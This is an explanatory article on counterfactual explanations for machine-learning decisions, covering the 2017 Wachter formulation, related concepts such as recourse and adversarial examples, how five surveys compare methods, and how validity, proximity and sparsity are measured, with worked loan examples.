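# Surveys of counterfactual explanation methods and the criteria they use

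## What a counterfactual explanation is

A counterfactual explanation, or counterfactual, is a changed version of an input to a machine-learning model that would have received a different, specified prediction from the same model. It shows how the data would have had to differ to change an automated decision. Machine-learning models now inform decisions in lending, medicine, hiring and criminal justice, and many are too complex for people to understand by inspecting them. Counterfactuals are part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make these models' outputs understandable to people. Researchers have published many methods for generating counterfactuals, which are algorithms that search for the changed input. Surveys compare these methods by criteria such as how small the change is and whether a person could carry it out.

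### A refused loan

The usual example is a loan. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) describes Alice, who asks a bank for a mortgage. The bank uses a model that takes in four facts about her, called features: income, credit score, education and age. The model is a function, f, learned from past cases, that takes Alice's feature values, x, and returns a prediction, f(x). The prediction may be "approve" or "refuse", or a score that the bank compares with a cut-off. If every possible applicant is a point in a space with one axis per feature, the model divides that space into a region of approvals and a region of refusals. The border between them is called the decision boundary, and Alice is on the refusal side.

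A common way to explain a decision such as a credit refusal is to weight each feature by how much it contributed to the prediction, as the popular tools LIME and SHAP do. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) show that these weights don't tell the applicant what would change the decision. If income and loan amount have the largest weights, the applicant still cannot tell whether changing one of them would be enough, whether both would have to change, or whether even changing both would fall short. The weights also usually explain the score, while the decision depends on which side of a cut-off the score falls, so a feature can have a large effect on the score without changing the decision.

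A counterfactual for Alice might be that the bank would have approved her with $10,000 more income, a master's degree, or some mix of the two. This gives her a point on the other side of the model's decision boundary and shows how it differs from her own. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual does not identify the main reason for the original refusal. It will also hold in the future only if the bank is still using the same model when Alice reapplies.

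### The formulation of 2017

Most of the later literature starts from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their example is an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. In their general definition, some variables take new values, all the others stay constant, and the model returns a different score. Ideally the new values depart from the old ones as little as possible. As an optimisation problem, this reads:

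minimise d(x, x′) over x′, subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the original input, x′ is the counterfactual, y′ is the prediction the person wanted, and d measures the distance between two inputs. The constraint ensures that the model predicts y′ for x′, and minimising d keeps the change from x small.

Constraints of this kind are awkward for the optimisers that train neural networks, so Wachter and colleagues work with a penalty form:

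λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is the squared gap between the prediction for x′ and the desired prediction y′, so it is zero when x′ hits the target. The second is the distance between x′ and the original input x. The number λ (lambda) weights the first term against the second. When λ is small, the best x′ stays close to x even if it misses the target, but as λ grows, x′ has to move to reduce the miss. The full problem is to minimise over x′ the maximum over λ. If f(x′) misses y′ at all, λ can grow until the first term exceeds any bound, so only inputs that hit the target remain, as in the constrained version.

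To see what λ does, suppose the bank's model used income alone and gave 0.1 points for every $10,000, so that an applicant with an income of $40,000 scores 0.4. Suppose also that the target is 0.5 and that distance is the change in income in units of $10,000. For any λ up to 50, the penalty form is smallest when income does not change at all. The minimum is at $45,000 for λ = 100, $49,500 for λ = 1,000 and $49,900 for λ = 5,000. It approaches $50,000 as λ grows but never reaches it. In practice, Wachter and colleagues therefore solve for x′, raise λ, solve again, and stop when the result is close enough. In their test on a diabetes data set, where the target was a risk score of 0.5, the counterfactuals they print score 0.51. But if the bank refuses everyone below 0.5, the applicant would still be refused at $49,900, so somebody has to check that the counterfactual actually gets the intended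 decision.

The search works like training, except that it keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the input instead. Wachter and colleagues used ADAM, a standard training optimiser, and started it from several random points because a single run can settle on a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall. Different runs can end at different counterfactuals for the same person.

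Researchers disagree about who came first. Verma and colleagues credit the 2017 paper. Fernández-Loría and colleagues, who include Foster Provost, credit a 2014 article by David Martens and Provost. That article explained why a model had put a document in a given class by finding words whose removal would change the result. Wachter and colleagues knew that work and judged it too closely tied to documents to generalise. Fernández-Loría and colleagues call this a misreading and extend the approach to other kinds of data. Later methods mostly modify the 2017 formula.

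### Explaining a decision without disclosing the model

The formula came out of a legal argument. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and lawyers disagreed about whether it gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, which is not binding. Wachter and colleagues held that no binding right existed, and that such a right would cover few decisions anyway. They also saw two practical obstacles: the inner workings of a complex model are very hard to convey to a layperson (even the small neural network in one of their experiments had 941 weights), and companies have an interest in keeping those workings secret.

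Wachter and colleagues proposed explaining the decision without disclosing the model. A counterfactual refers only to facts about the applicant and to the outcome, so the bank can supply it without publishing its code or anyone else's data. They wanted it to help people understand a decision, contest it (for example, if the recorded income is wrong) and get a better result next time. They acknowledged that too many counterfactuals could still expose a trade secret or let applicants game the system, and that a few individual explanations cannot supply the statistical evidence needed for an audit for racial bias.

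The 2017 premise that no binding right to explanation exists is now out of date. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result, and that handing over a complex formula would not satisfy it. It added that the national court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell the customer how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual. The ruling therefore gives some judicial support to the kind of explanation proposed on the 2017 premise. However, the company must also explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and a single changed income figure may not do that.

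### Neighbouring concepts

Several other ideas share the formula or the vocabulary, and papers do not always keep them apart.

**Recourse** means the actions a person can take to reverse an unfavourable automated decision. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) distinguish between asking what profile would have got the loan and asking what actions would have produced that profile. A counterfactual in the 2017 sense answers only the first question. For example, Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict first-year law-school grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance-exam score. For one Black student with a below-average prediction, the counterfactual was a higher exam score together with being white. This exposes the model's dependence on race but offers the student no recourse. Verma and colleagues note that many later methods restrict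 the search to changes a person can make, which has blurred the difference between counterfactuals and recourse.

**Contrastive explanation** has a broad and a narrow meaning. Broadly, it is any answer to "why this rather than that?", and Karimi and colleagues use the term for counterfactual explanations. In the narrow sense, which Verma and colleagues describe, it explains a prediction by the presence of some features and the absence of others. Pertinent negatives are features whose absence is necessary for the prediction. Methods find them by looking for the smallest change that flips the result, much as they would for a counterfactual. Pertinent positives are features whose presence is minimally sufficient for the prediction. If Alice's income and credit score guaranteed a refusal whatever her education and age, that pair would be a pertinent positive. It would not be a counterfactual,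 because it doesn't describe a changed input that leads to approval.

**Adversarial examples** are the hardest to separate from counterfactual explanations. They are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets them wrong, and the search for them can use the same objective. Wachter and colleagues make this point about one well-known attack on image classifiers. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, consider the two formally equivalent but different in meaning, because a change explains something only if people can interpret what has changed. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, derive conditions under which popular methods from the two fields coincide, and upper bounds on the distance between their solutions.

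Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two concepts differ. An adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual only has to be classified differently from the original input. A counterfactual should also be as close to the original as possible, a requirement that can be relaxed for adversarial examples. In Freiesleben's example, an applicant gets a loan by declaring two more pets than she owns. Her circumstances haven't changed, so if the original refusal was correct, the approval is an error and the false application is an adversarial example. A €5,000 higher salary and one fewer outstanding loan would change her actual circumstances, and approval might then be correct.

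This seems the more useful way to distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples, but it depends on knowing the right answer, and the formula has no term for that. A method designed to produce explanations can therefore return an adversarial example instead. The risk is clearest with images, where changing scattered pixels may flip the prediction without giving a person anything to understand.

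**Causal counterfactuals** are claims about how the world would have turned out if something had been different. The philosopher David Lewis analysed them in terms of the "closest possible world" in which the supposition holds, and Wachter and colleagues borrowed that phrase. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defines them through equations that describe how one variable produces another. A counterfactual explanation makes a much narrower claim about what the model would output if some inputs changed and the rest stayed the same. Fernández-Loría and colleagues observe that this makes the explanation easy to verify by changing the inputs and checking the output, but that it need not reveal anything about causes outside the system.

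A counterfactual explanation describes how a model's output would change with its input, which may not match what would happen in the world. Wachter and colleagues mention someone who trusts people for being Capricorns. If a lender's model also favoured Capricorns, "with a birthday in early January you would have got the loan" could be a correct counterfactual explanation, though star signs have no effect on repayment. By contrast, "Alice would earn more if she had taken a master's degree" is a causal counterfactual about the labour market and involves no model. The difference matters when people treat an explanation as advice. If Alice is told that she would have got a loan with $10,000 more in income, she may have to change careers to earn it, and the move could alter other features that the counterfactual held constant.

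### One input, many valid counterfactuals

The constraint f(x′) = y′ can have many solutions. If $10,000 more income gets Alice her mortgage, $50,000 more presumably does too, and so does every other point in the approval region. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give an example of one decision with two quite different explanations. A system flags a card payment made abroad at a casino, but would have let it through if either the location had not been foreign or the type of purchase had not been unusual.

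Minimising the distance d narrows the set of possible counterfactuals, but the 2017 definition does not specify which distance to use. Wachter and colleagues suggest one as a sensible first choice and expect users to refine it for the task. They also doubt that the closest counterfactual is always the one to show, since it may change a feature that the person cannot, so they recommend offering several. Verma and colleagues illustrate another difficulty with two routes across a decision boundary. The shorter one ends at a combination of features unlike anything in the training data, while the longer one stays among combinations that do occur. Minimising distance alone would select the shorter route. It could also select making Alice ten years younger, if that were the smallest change that altered the decision. A method needs criteria beyond the original definition to rule out such answers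 or rank the ones that remain.

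## What the general surveys cover and how they compare methods

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers published five general surveys of counterfactual methods, which are not limited to one kind of data. They set out most of the criteria that researchers now use to choose among the many valid counterfactuals for one input. The surveys list many of the same methods but sort and label them differently, because their authors wanted to answer different questions.

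### The five surveys

In the earliest of these surveys, *On the computation of counterfactual explanations*, Artelt and Hammer (2019) point out that a good counterfactual can be very hard to find for a method that can only feed inputs to a model and read the outputs. With access to the model's internals, the search often becomes a standard mathematical problem, and they work out which problem that is for each common type of model.

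Logistic regression is one of the easy cases. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and would approve Alice if the total passed a threshold, so the condition for her approval is a single linear inequality. Finding the nearest point that satisfies it is a linear program if distance is a weighted sum of the changes in each feature, and a convex quadratic program if it is straight-line distance. Both problems are convex, so a solution better than all those near it is also the best overall. The search therefore doesn't need the several random starting points that the 2017 method needed.

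Other models are harder, such as Gaussian naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent and normally distributed within each class. Its decision boundary can curve in ways that make the problem non-convex, in which case Artelt and Hammer suggest an approximate solution. Discrete features, such as the number of credit cards, turn even the linear case into a mixed-integer program. These programs can take impractically long to solve exactly, although fast approximate solvers exist. Some of the derivations were new, so the paper is partly a review and partly a proposal of methods. It uses only the two terms of the 2017 formula, prediction and distance, and leaves plausibility to future research.

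Verma and colleagues wanted to know which desirable properties each method takes into account. They started with five recommended papers and followed the references. They then searched Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar for "counterfactual explanations", "recourse" and "inverse classification", another name for changing an input so that a model puts it in a desired class. They covered the five years up to 31 July 2020 and ended up with 39 papers, all on machine learning and mainly on classification. The journal version, *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* by Verma, Boonsanong and colleagues (2024), covers more than 350 papers.

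In *A Survey of Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Methods*, Stepin, Alonso and colleagues (2021) systematically reviewed the literature on theoretical accounts of explanation and on computational frameworks that generate explanations. They examined how well the frameworks were grounded in the theories, found several shortcomings, and proposed a taxonomy that covers both the theories and the frameworks.

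Karimi and colleagues reviewed methods for recourse in a survey whose journal version appeared in 2022. Their table lists 60 methods dated from March 2014 to November 2020. One half describes the problem each method addresses: the types of model and data it accepts, and whether it allows for actionability, plausibility, diversity and sparsity. The other half describes the solution, including the algorithm and the access it needs to the model. It also records whether the developers analysed how close the method comes to the best answer, how often it finds any answer, and how long it takes. Karimi and colleagues conclude that most of the literature covers how to show people which profile would have succeeded, but not which actions would get them there.

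The last of the five sorts methods by how they search. Of the 60 methods in the table that Guidotti (2022) compiled for *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them*, 30 use optimisation. Their developers write the desired properties into a formula and minimise it with an existing algorithm, as Wachter and colleagues did. Another 20 use heuristics, making a series of local choices that each reduce some cost. Five rely on decision trees, which are flowcharts of tests on the features, and look for the tests that would have to come out differently. Four pick a real example from a data set, and one simply tries out possible changes. The table also shows how much of this work concerns one kind of data: 40 of the 60 methods accept only tabular data. (Guidotti's article went online in 2022 but into a print issue only in 2024, so papers cite it under either year.)

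Guidotti also justifies another survey by describing gaps in the existing ones. In this account, Artelt and Hammer offer no real taxonomy, Verma and colleagues say little about how the methods work, and Stepin and colleagues focus more on definitions than on search strategies. Karimi and colleagues have a similar taxonomy but give few details of individual methods. These descriptions are fair, but the gaps mostly reflect what each team set out to do.

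The way the reviewers collected papers is a more serious limitation. Guidotti started from highly cited papers, followed citations backwards and forwards for up to two steps, and searched the web with keywords from those papers. Verma and colleagues used much the same method. It tends to find work that one research community already cites, and it can miss the same idea in another field under another name. Guidotti argued that a systematic keyword search was practically impossible because authors use so many different terms. That seems too strong, since Stepin and colleagues carried out a systematic review. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is also a systematic review. It combined PRISMA, a set of guidelines for documenting how reviewers find and select studies, with a statistical technique that groups articles by topic.

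About three-quarters of the methods in Guidotti's table also appear in Karimi and colleagues' table, sometimes under a different name. So when both surveys find that few methods address a criterion, this is closer to one observation than two.

### One criterion under several names

Stepin and colleagues concentrate on concepts of explanation. The other four surveys assess algorithms, and they use broadly the same criteria in different words.

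| Criterion | Artelt and Hammer | Verma and colleagues | Karimi and colleagues | Guidotti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Loss on the prediction | Validity | Constraint on the prediction | Validity |
| Proximity | Regularisation | Proximity | Distance, kept apart from the cost of acting | Similarity |
| Sparsity | No separate term | Sparsity | Sparsity | Minimality |
| Actionability | Feasibility, left to future work | Actionability; "feature preference" in the table | Actionability or feasibility | Actionability |
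| Plausibility | Plausibility, left to future work | Data manifold closeness | Plausibility, in three forms | Plausibility |
| Causal relations between features | No separate term | Causality | Part of the model of a person's actions | Causality |
| Diversity | No separate term | Diversity; "multiple counterfactuals" in the table | Diversity | Diversity |
| Robustness | No separate term | Stability, as an open problem | Not in the table of methods | Stability |
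| Speed | Efficiency | Amortised inference; generation time | Run time | Efficiency |

The term "feasibility" causes the most confusion. Karimi and colleagues use it as a synonym for actionability. Guidotti records it as a synonym for both actionability and plausibility. Verma and colleagues use it for a metric of whether a counterfactual respects the causal relations between features. If a paper calls a counterfactual for Alice "feasible", the word might therefore mean that she could make the change, that applicants like the changed Alice exist, or that the counterfactual raises her age enough to allow for the new degree.

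"Stability" also has two meanings. Guidotti calls a method stable if two similar people with the same prediction receive similar counterfactuals. Verma and colleagues call a single counterfactual stable if it gets the desired prediction for sound reasons and not because of a quirk of the classifier, such as overfitting.

"The smallest change" can mean the fewest changed features or the smallest overall change. Guidotti calls the first "minimality" and the second "similarity". In Guidotti's example, a customer could get a loan by raising their yearly income from $12,000 to $15,000, which changes one feature. Paying off other debts and owning a car would change two features, but the overall change might be smaller. Guidotti leaves the meaning of "minimal" open in the general definition because the right choice depends on the application.

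Guidotti's survey is the only one to include discriminative power, the criterion that someone comparing the original input with the counterfactual should be able to see why the two belong in different classes. A counterfactual in which an applicant gets a loan by declaring two more pets would presumably fail. The criterion depends on human judgement, but researchers usually replace this with a simple model meant to approximate it.

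### The Verma rubric column by column

The clearest example of how surveys compare methods is a table that Verma and colleagues published in 2020, with one row per method and nine columns of properties. They describe all 39 papers they review as proposing methods, but the table has only 29 rows. The difference of ten matches the number of papers they discuss in a separate section on other work, which include the survey by Artelt and Hammer.

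| Column | What the entry records | Entries for the 29 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | What the method has to see of the model | Outputs only: 10; gradients: 9; all internals: 8; outputs or gradients: 2 |
| Model type | Which models the method can explain | Any: 10; differentiable: 11; linear or tree-based: 8 |
| Amortised inference | Whether it can handle new inputs without a new search | Yes: 1 |
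| Several counterfactuals | Whether it can return more than one for an input | Yes: 8 |
| Sparsity | How it limits the number of changed features, if it does | Some mechanism: 18 |
| Data manifold | Whether it keeps counterfactuals close to the training data | Yes: 11 |
| Causal relation | Whether it considers how features affect one another | Yes: 3 |
| Feature preference | Whether it considers which features a person can change | Yes: 10 |
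| Categorical distance | Whether it measures distance separately for categories | Separate measure: 6; not applicable: 2; none: 21 |

The access a method needs to a model limits the types of model it can explain. The ten methods that need only outputs work with any model. Methods that use gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each input, need a differentiable model (one whose output changes smoothly), so they suit neural networks but not decision trees. The methods that need access to all of a model's internals either use a solver or work through the branches of decision trees. Solvers can give guarantees about the answer, but Verma and colleagues note that they work only for models with a linear or piecewise linear structure.

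**Amortised inference** concerns the computation needed to produce counterfactuals for many people. Most methods solve a new optimisation problem for every applicant. The one exception in the table, by Divyat Mahajan and others, trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and generate new examples. Once trained, the network produces counterfactuals for any applicant without further optimisation.

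**Several counterfactuals** is a weaker property than diversity. Eight methods can return more than one answer for the same person. Verma and colleagues say that these answers generally differ by some measure of diversity, but the entry does not show by how much. Three incomes within a few hundred dollars of each other would count as several counterfactuals but give the applicant hardly any choice.

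**Sparsity** has more positive entries than any other criterion, but they mean quite different things. Two methods impose a hard limit on the number of features changed. One changes a single feature. Nine depend on the L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes, which favours changing few features but sets no maximum. The 2017 method is among these nine. Its formula has no separate term for sparsity, so the entry refers to the distance it already minimises. Two methods first find a counterfactual, then restore features to their original values, starting with the smallest change, for as long as the prediction stays different.

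The **data manifold** is the region of the feature space where real data lie. Some of the 11 methods use an autoencoder to model the data, and others penalise distance from the nearest training examples. FACE, by Rafael Poyiadzi and others, links similar training examples into a network and finds the shortest path through it to one with the desired prediction. FACE and the autoencoder methods get the same "yes" for this criterion, although a counterfactual from FACE is a real training example and one from an autoencoder is only as realistic as the autoencoder's model of the data.

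The **causal relation** column has only three "yes" entries, two of them for methods by Karimi and others. According to Verma and colleagues, those two need a complete causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each feature to every feature it affects. Such graphs are rarely available. The third method, by Mahajan and others, can work with a partial graph. A bank that sees "yes" in this column would still have to check whether it has the causal knowledge the method assumes.

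**Feature preference** mostly means the user can mark features such as race as unchangeable. Only Mahajan and colleagues try to learn what a particular person would prefer to change. Verma and colleagues enter "no" for two methods that weight features by their importance to the model, since that importance doesn't show what an applicant wants.

**Categorical distance** measures changes in features such as type of housing, whose values are names rather than quantities. A common approach gives every category its own column of zeros and ones, but a gradient search can then end at 0.6 of one category and 0.4 of another. Five methods instead count a change of category as a distance of one and no change as zero, and a sixth uses a learned numerical representation. Of the 21 methods without a separate measure, at least two leave out categorical features because they cannot handle them, while methods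 that use genetic algorithms or logic solvers can handle them naturally.

The entries show that in mid-2020 developers were working on these criteria separately. No method in the table covers all four of sparsity, data manifold, causal relation and feature preference, and four methods cover none of them. Only MOC, by Susanne Dandl and others, combines sparsity, data manifold and feature preference. The table predates most of the papers in the 2024 version, so it can't be used to estimate what share of methods address each criterion today.

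### Why the tables cannot rank methods

A "yes" in the rubric means that a method has some mechanism for a criterion, such as a term in its formula, regardless of how well the mechanism works. A method with a "no" under sparsity might still change fewer features on a given data set than one with a weak sparsity penalty. Verma and colleagues also list metrics that developers use to test their methods, but they do not report scores for each method, and they note that some of the papers used none of these metrics and showed only a couple of example counterfactuals. A method can therefore get a "yes" for its design without any measurement of its results.

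The rubric also has no columns for validity, proximity or robustness. All the methods aim for a counterfactual that gets the desired prediction, but some fail more often than others, and the table does not show how often each one fails.

Karimi and colleagues use a finer scale with four grades of support. The top grade is for settings that the developers tested, and the next is for settings where the method would naturally extend. For instance, a method that needs only a model's outputs gets credit for every type of model, even if its developers tried it on only a few. A third grade covers partial support, such as a method that accepts numbers and yes-or-no features but not categories. The scale separates what researchers have tried from what should work in principle, but it doesn't measure quality, and Karimi and colleagues warn readers not to use the table as a ranking.

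The surveys also classify individual methods differently. MACE, short for "model-agnostic counterfactual explanations", translates the search into logic and passes it to a solver. Guidotti's table lists it as model-agnostic, while Verma and colleagues list it as needing complete access to a linear model. Karimi and colleagues, three of whom helped develop MACE, list it as white-box, meaning that it needs access to the model's internals. The surveys probably differ because "agnostic" can mean either that a method works for several families of model or that it needs only their outputs.

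The surveys also classify the 2017 method differently. Verma and colleagues mark it "no" for producing several counterfactuals, presumably because each run returns only one. Karimi and colleagues count it among the approaches to diversity because repeated runs can return different counterfactuals. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone choosing a method from the tables would get opposite impressions.

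Comparing the methods' quality requires running them on the same data. Guidotti did this for a selection of them and found that none guaranteed all the desired properties at once.

### Reviews since 2022

Several later reviews cover a single criterion or kind of data. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) covers diversity, and *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, by Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, covers robustness. *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), by Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues, reviews methods for graph neural networks, which make predictions about things like molecules and social communities. It proposes a taxonomy and a common notation for that area, along with data sets and metrics for comparing methods.

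Researchers still cite the general surveys. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) cites Artelt and Hammer, Karimi and colleagues, and Guidotti. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), which returns to the computational questions Artelt and Hammer raised, cites the 2024 version of the Verma review.

In the broadest recent review, *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) examined how AI explanations of every kind are evaluated. They followed the PRISMA guidelines and identified 362 publications that introduce or use metrics for explanations. They considered only metrics that a computer can calculate without asking people, and sorted them into 41 groups by how they work. They then classified the groups by type of explanation, context of the evaluation, and seven desirable qualities: parsimony, plausibility, coverage,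 fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency.

These qualities only partly match the criteria for counterfactuals. Parsimony is close to sparsity, and continuity is roughly what Guidotti calls stability. In the wider field, plausibility usually means that an explanation seems right to people, and Dembinsky and colleagues stress that such an explanation need not be faithful to the model. In the counterfactual surveys, plausibility means instead that the changed input resembles data that could occur. The seven qualities don't include actionability or diversity. This is understandable because the framework also has to fit heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction and don't recommend any change.

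Dembinsky and colleagues also tabulate 30 earlier reviews and the number of metrics in each. A 2024 review of counterfactuals by Bayrak and Bach has 66, while the Verma review has nine. Part of the gap exists because Verma and colleagues grouped similar metrics. Their entry for proximity covers several distance measures and several ways of putting features such as age and income on a common scale, so two papers that both report proximity may have calculated different things.

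## Validity, proximity and sparsity

Most comparisons of counterfactual methods report how often a method succeeds (validity), how far its counterfactuals lie from the original inputs (proximity) and how many features they change (sparsity). Researchers calculate each of these in several ways. The scores also affect one another, so a method can appear to find closer counterfactuals because it fails on difficult inputs.

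### Validity as a rate

Each counterfactual is either valid or not, so a method's validity is a rate, but papers calculate it with different denominators. Verma and colleagues divide the number of valid counterfactuals by the number the method generated. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022), in *NICE*, divide by the number of inputs and call the result coverage. If a method returns 50 counterfactuals for 100 refused applicants, and the model would approve all 50, its validity is 100% by the Verma definition and its coverage is 50%.

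Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, a method that returns a set of counterfactuals for each input. They measure validity by dividing the number of distinct valid counterfactuals by the number requested, so ten copies of the same valid counterfactual score 10%. A counterfactual counts as valid if its model score is above 0.5. *Adaptive Group-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Time-Series Rehabilitation Data* (2026) requires a probability of at least 0.8 for the desired class. *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark, also covers models that predict a quantity instead of a class. For those models, it measures validity as the average gap between the prediction and the target, so lower is better.

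Differences in validity also distort comparisons of average distance, because applicants for whom a method finds no counterfactual are left out of its average. Suppose method A finds counterfactuals for 50 of 100 applicants, all at a distance of 1. Method B finds equally close ones for the same 50 people and finds counterfactuals for the other 50 at a distance of 3. A's average distance is 1 and B's is 2, so A looks better, although B does at least as well for every applicant. The cases a method fails on are often far from the decision boundary, so leaving them out lowers its average distance.

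This way of averaging is still common. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi (2026), in *FlowCF*, calculate every metric except validity over the valid counterfactuals only. An average distance calculated this way can leave out more than half of the inputs. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, which compares metrics with people's ratings, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) ran one established method on three data sets. The method found valid counterfactuals for 755 of 1,625 mushrooms, 211 of 423 people in a data set on obesity and 25 of 60 heart patients.

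Success rates also differ widely between methods. Brughmans and colleagues tested ten methods, including four versions of their own, on 40 data sets. Five of the ten always found a counterfactual. The other five had average coverage of 49% to 78% when the model was a neural network, and 39% to 72% when it was a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

One solution is to compare methods only on the inputs that both of them solve. Mothilal and colleagues did this when a rival method could not return enough counterfactuals for some inputs. In the example above, A and B would tie at a distance of 1, which is a fair comparison of closeness but ignores the inputs that only B can solve. Brughmans and colleagues instead rank the methods on each input and give the worst rank to any method that finds nothing. B would rank first on all 100 inputs, while A would tie for first on 50 and come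 last on the rest. This corrects the distortion, but it combines closeness and coverage in one number, which favours methods with full coverage, such as their own. Reporting coverage alongside the distances on shared inputs would show both.

A method may also reach 100% validity because of how it is built. NICE starts from the nearest training example of the other class that the model classifies correctly. It copies that example's values into the original input, one feature at a time, until the prediction changes. If it has to copy every value, it ends up with the training example, which is valid by definition. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (Isa, Boukari and Aliyu, 2026) reports perfect validity for a method that falls back on a similar procedure when its main search fails three times, so the score doesn't show how often the main search succeeded.

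### What each distance treats as equal

Proximity depends on a choice of distance, and each distance treats some very different changes as equal.

| Distance | Calculation | Changes that it treats as equal |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of features changed | A $200 raise and a $10,000 raise |
| L1, or Manhattan | Sum of the sizes of the changes | One change of 3 units and three changes of 1 unit |
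| L2, or Euclidean | Square root of the sum of the squared changes | One change of 5 units and a pair of changes of 3 and 4 units |
| L1 divided by the median absolute deviation | Each change divided by the feature's typical deviation, then added up | A typical deviation in income and a typical deviation in age |
| L1 divided by the range | Each change divided by the gap between the feature's highest and lowest values, then added up | A move from the lowest income to the highest and a move from the lowest age to the highest |
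| Indicator distance, for categories | 1 if the category changes, 0 if it does not | A step from high school to a bachelor's degree and a step from high school to a doctorate |
| Gower distance | Average over all features, using the range for numbers and the indicator for categories | A move from the lowest income to the highest and a change from renting to owning |

L0 is the usual measure of sparsity. Brughmans and colleagues use the example of the two raises to explain why they call L0 a very rough measure of distance.

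L1 and L2 combine changes in different features, so the features need a common scale. Otherwise a dollar of income would count as much as a year of age. One option is to divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of people's values from the feature's median. If five applicants earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $200,000, the median is $40,000 and the MAD is $10,000, so a $10,000 raise counts as 1. Dividing by the range of $180,000 would make the same raise count as only 0.06. If the richest applicant earned $60,000 instead, the MAD would stay the same, but the range would shrink to $40,000, and dividing by it would make the raise count as 0.25.

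Wachter and colleagues recommended the L1 distance with each feature's change divided by its MAD. They wanted to allow larger changes in features that vary a lot between people, and they preferred the MAD to the more usual standard deviation because outliers affect it less. However, the MAD is zero when more than half of the people share the same value, as might happen with the number of missed payments. The method can't divide by zero, so it needs another scale for that feature. Verma and colleagues cite three papers that divide by the MAD and three that divide by the range.

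Wachter and colleagues used a law-school example to show how much the choice of distance matters. One student had an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an entrance-exam score of 18.3, and the target was an average predicted first-year grade. With an unscaled squared L2 distance, the counterfactual had a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible on the usual four-point scale, and an exam score of 20.6. Grades vary much less than exam scores, so without scaling a huge change in grades looks small. After scaling by the standard deviation, the counterfactual had a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. With L1 divided by the MAD, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and only the exam score changed, to 34.9. The student's race was the same in all three counterfactuals.

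Categories have no natural scale. Mothilal and colleagues considered measures based on how common each category is, but a common category is not necessarily easy to move into. For example, a new degree is hard to get however many people have one. They therefore chose the indicator distance, which is simple but doesn't reflect difficulty either, since it counts every change of category equally.

Data with both numbers and categories need a rule for combining them. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists Gower distance as one of the common choices. Brughmans and colleagues use the same rule for each feature but add the results instead of averaging them. In both versions, a change of category counts as much as a move across the whole range of a number. For the five applicants above, switching from renting to owning would count as much as $180,000 of income, so a method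 that minimises Gower distance would raise someone's income by $170,000 rather than make that switch. *CEL* combines L2 distance for numbers with a measure of how many categories differ, weighted by the number of features of each kind.

### A linear example

A linear model makes it possible to work out exactly how the distance affects the answer. Suppose the bank scales Alice's features and adds them up with weights of 3 for income, 2 for credit score and 1 for education, and that her total is 6 points too low. One unit more of income then gives her 3 points, one unit of credit score gives her 2, and one unit of education gives her 1. If a, b and c are the changes in the three features, she reaches the decision boundary when

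3a + 2b + c = 6

Many combinations satisfy this equation. Five of them are:

| Change in income, credit score and education | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 3, 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.73 |
| 1.29, 0.86, 0.43 | 3 | 2.57 | 1.60 |

L1 is smallest when Alice changes only her income, by 2. Each unit of change adds the same amount to L1, whichever feature it goes to and however much that feature has already changed. The way to gain 6 points with the smallest L1 is therefore to put every unit into the feature that earns the most points per unit, which is income. A unit of change never earns more than 3 points, so 6 points need at least 2 units.

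L2 is smallest when Alice changes all three features in proportion to their weights. The solution is 6/14 times (3, 2, 1), where 14 is the sum of the squared weights, which gives 1.29, 0.86 and 0.43. L2 squares each change, so the first small step in a feature adds very little to the sum and each further step adds more. Spreading the change across features therefore reduces L2. Suppose Alice starts from the L1 solution, raises her income by 0.1 less and makes up the lost points with 0.15 of credit score. L1 rises from 2 to 2.05, but L2 falls from 2 to about 1.91.

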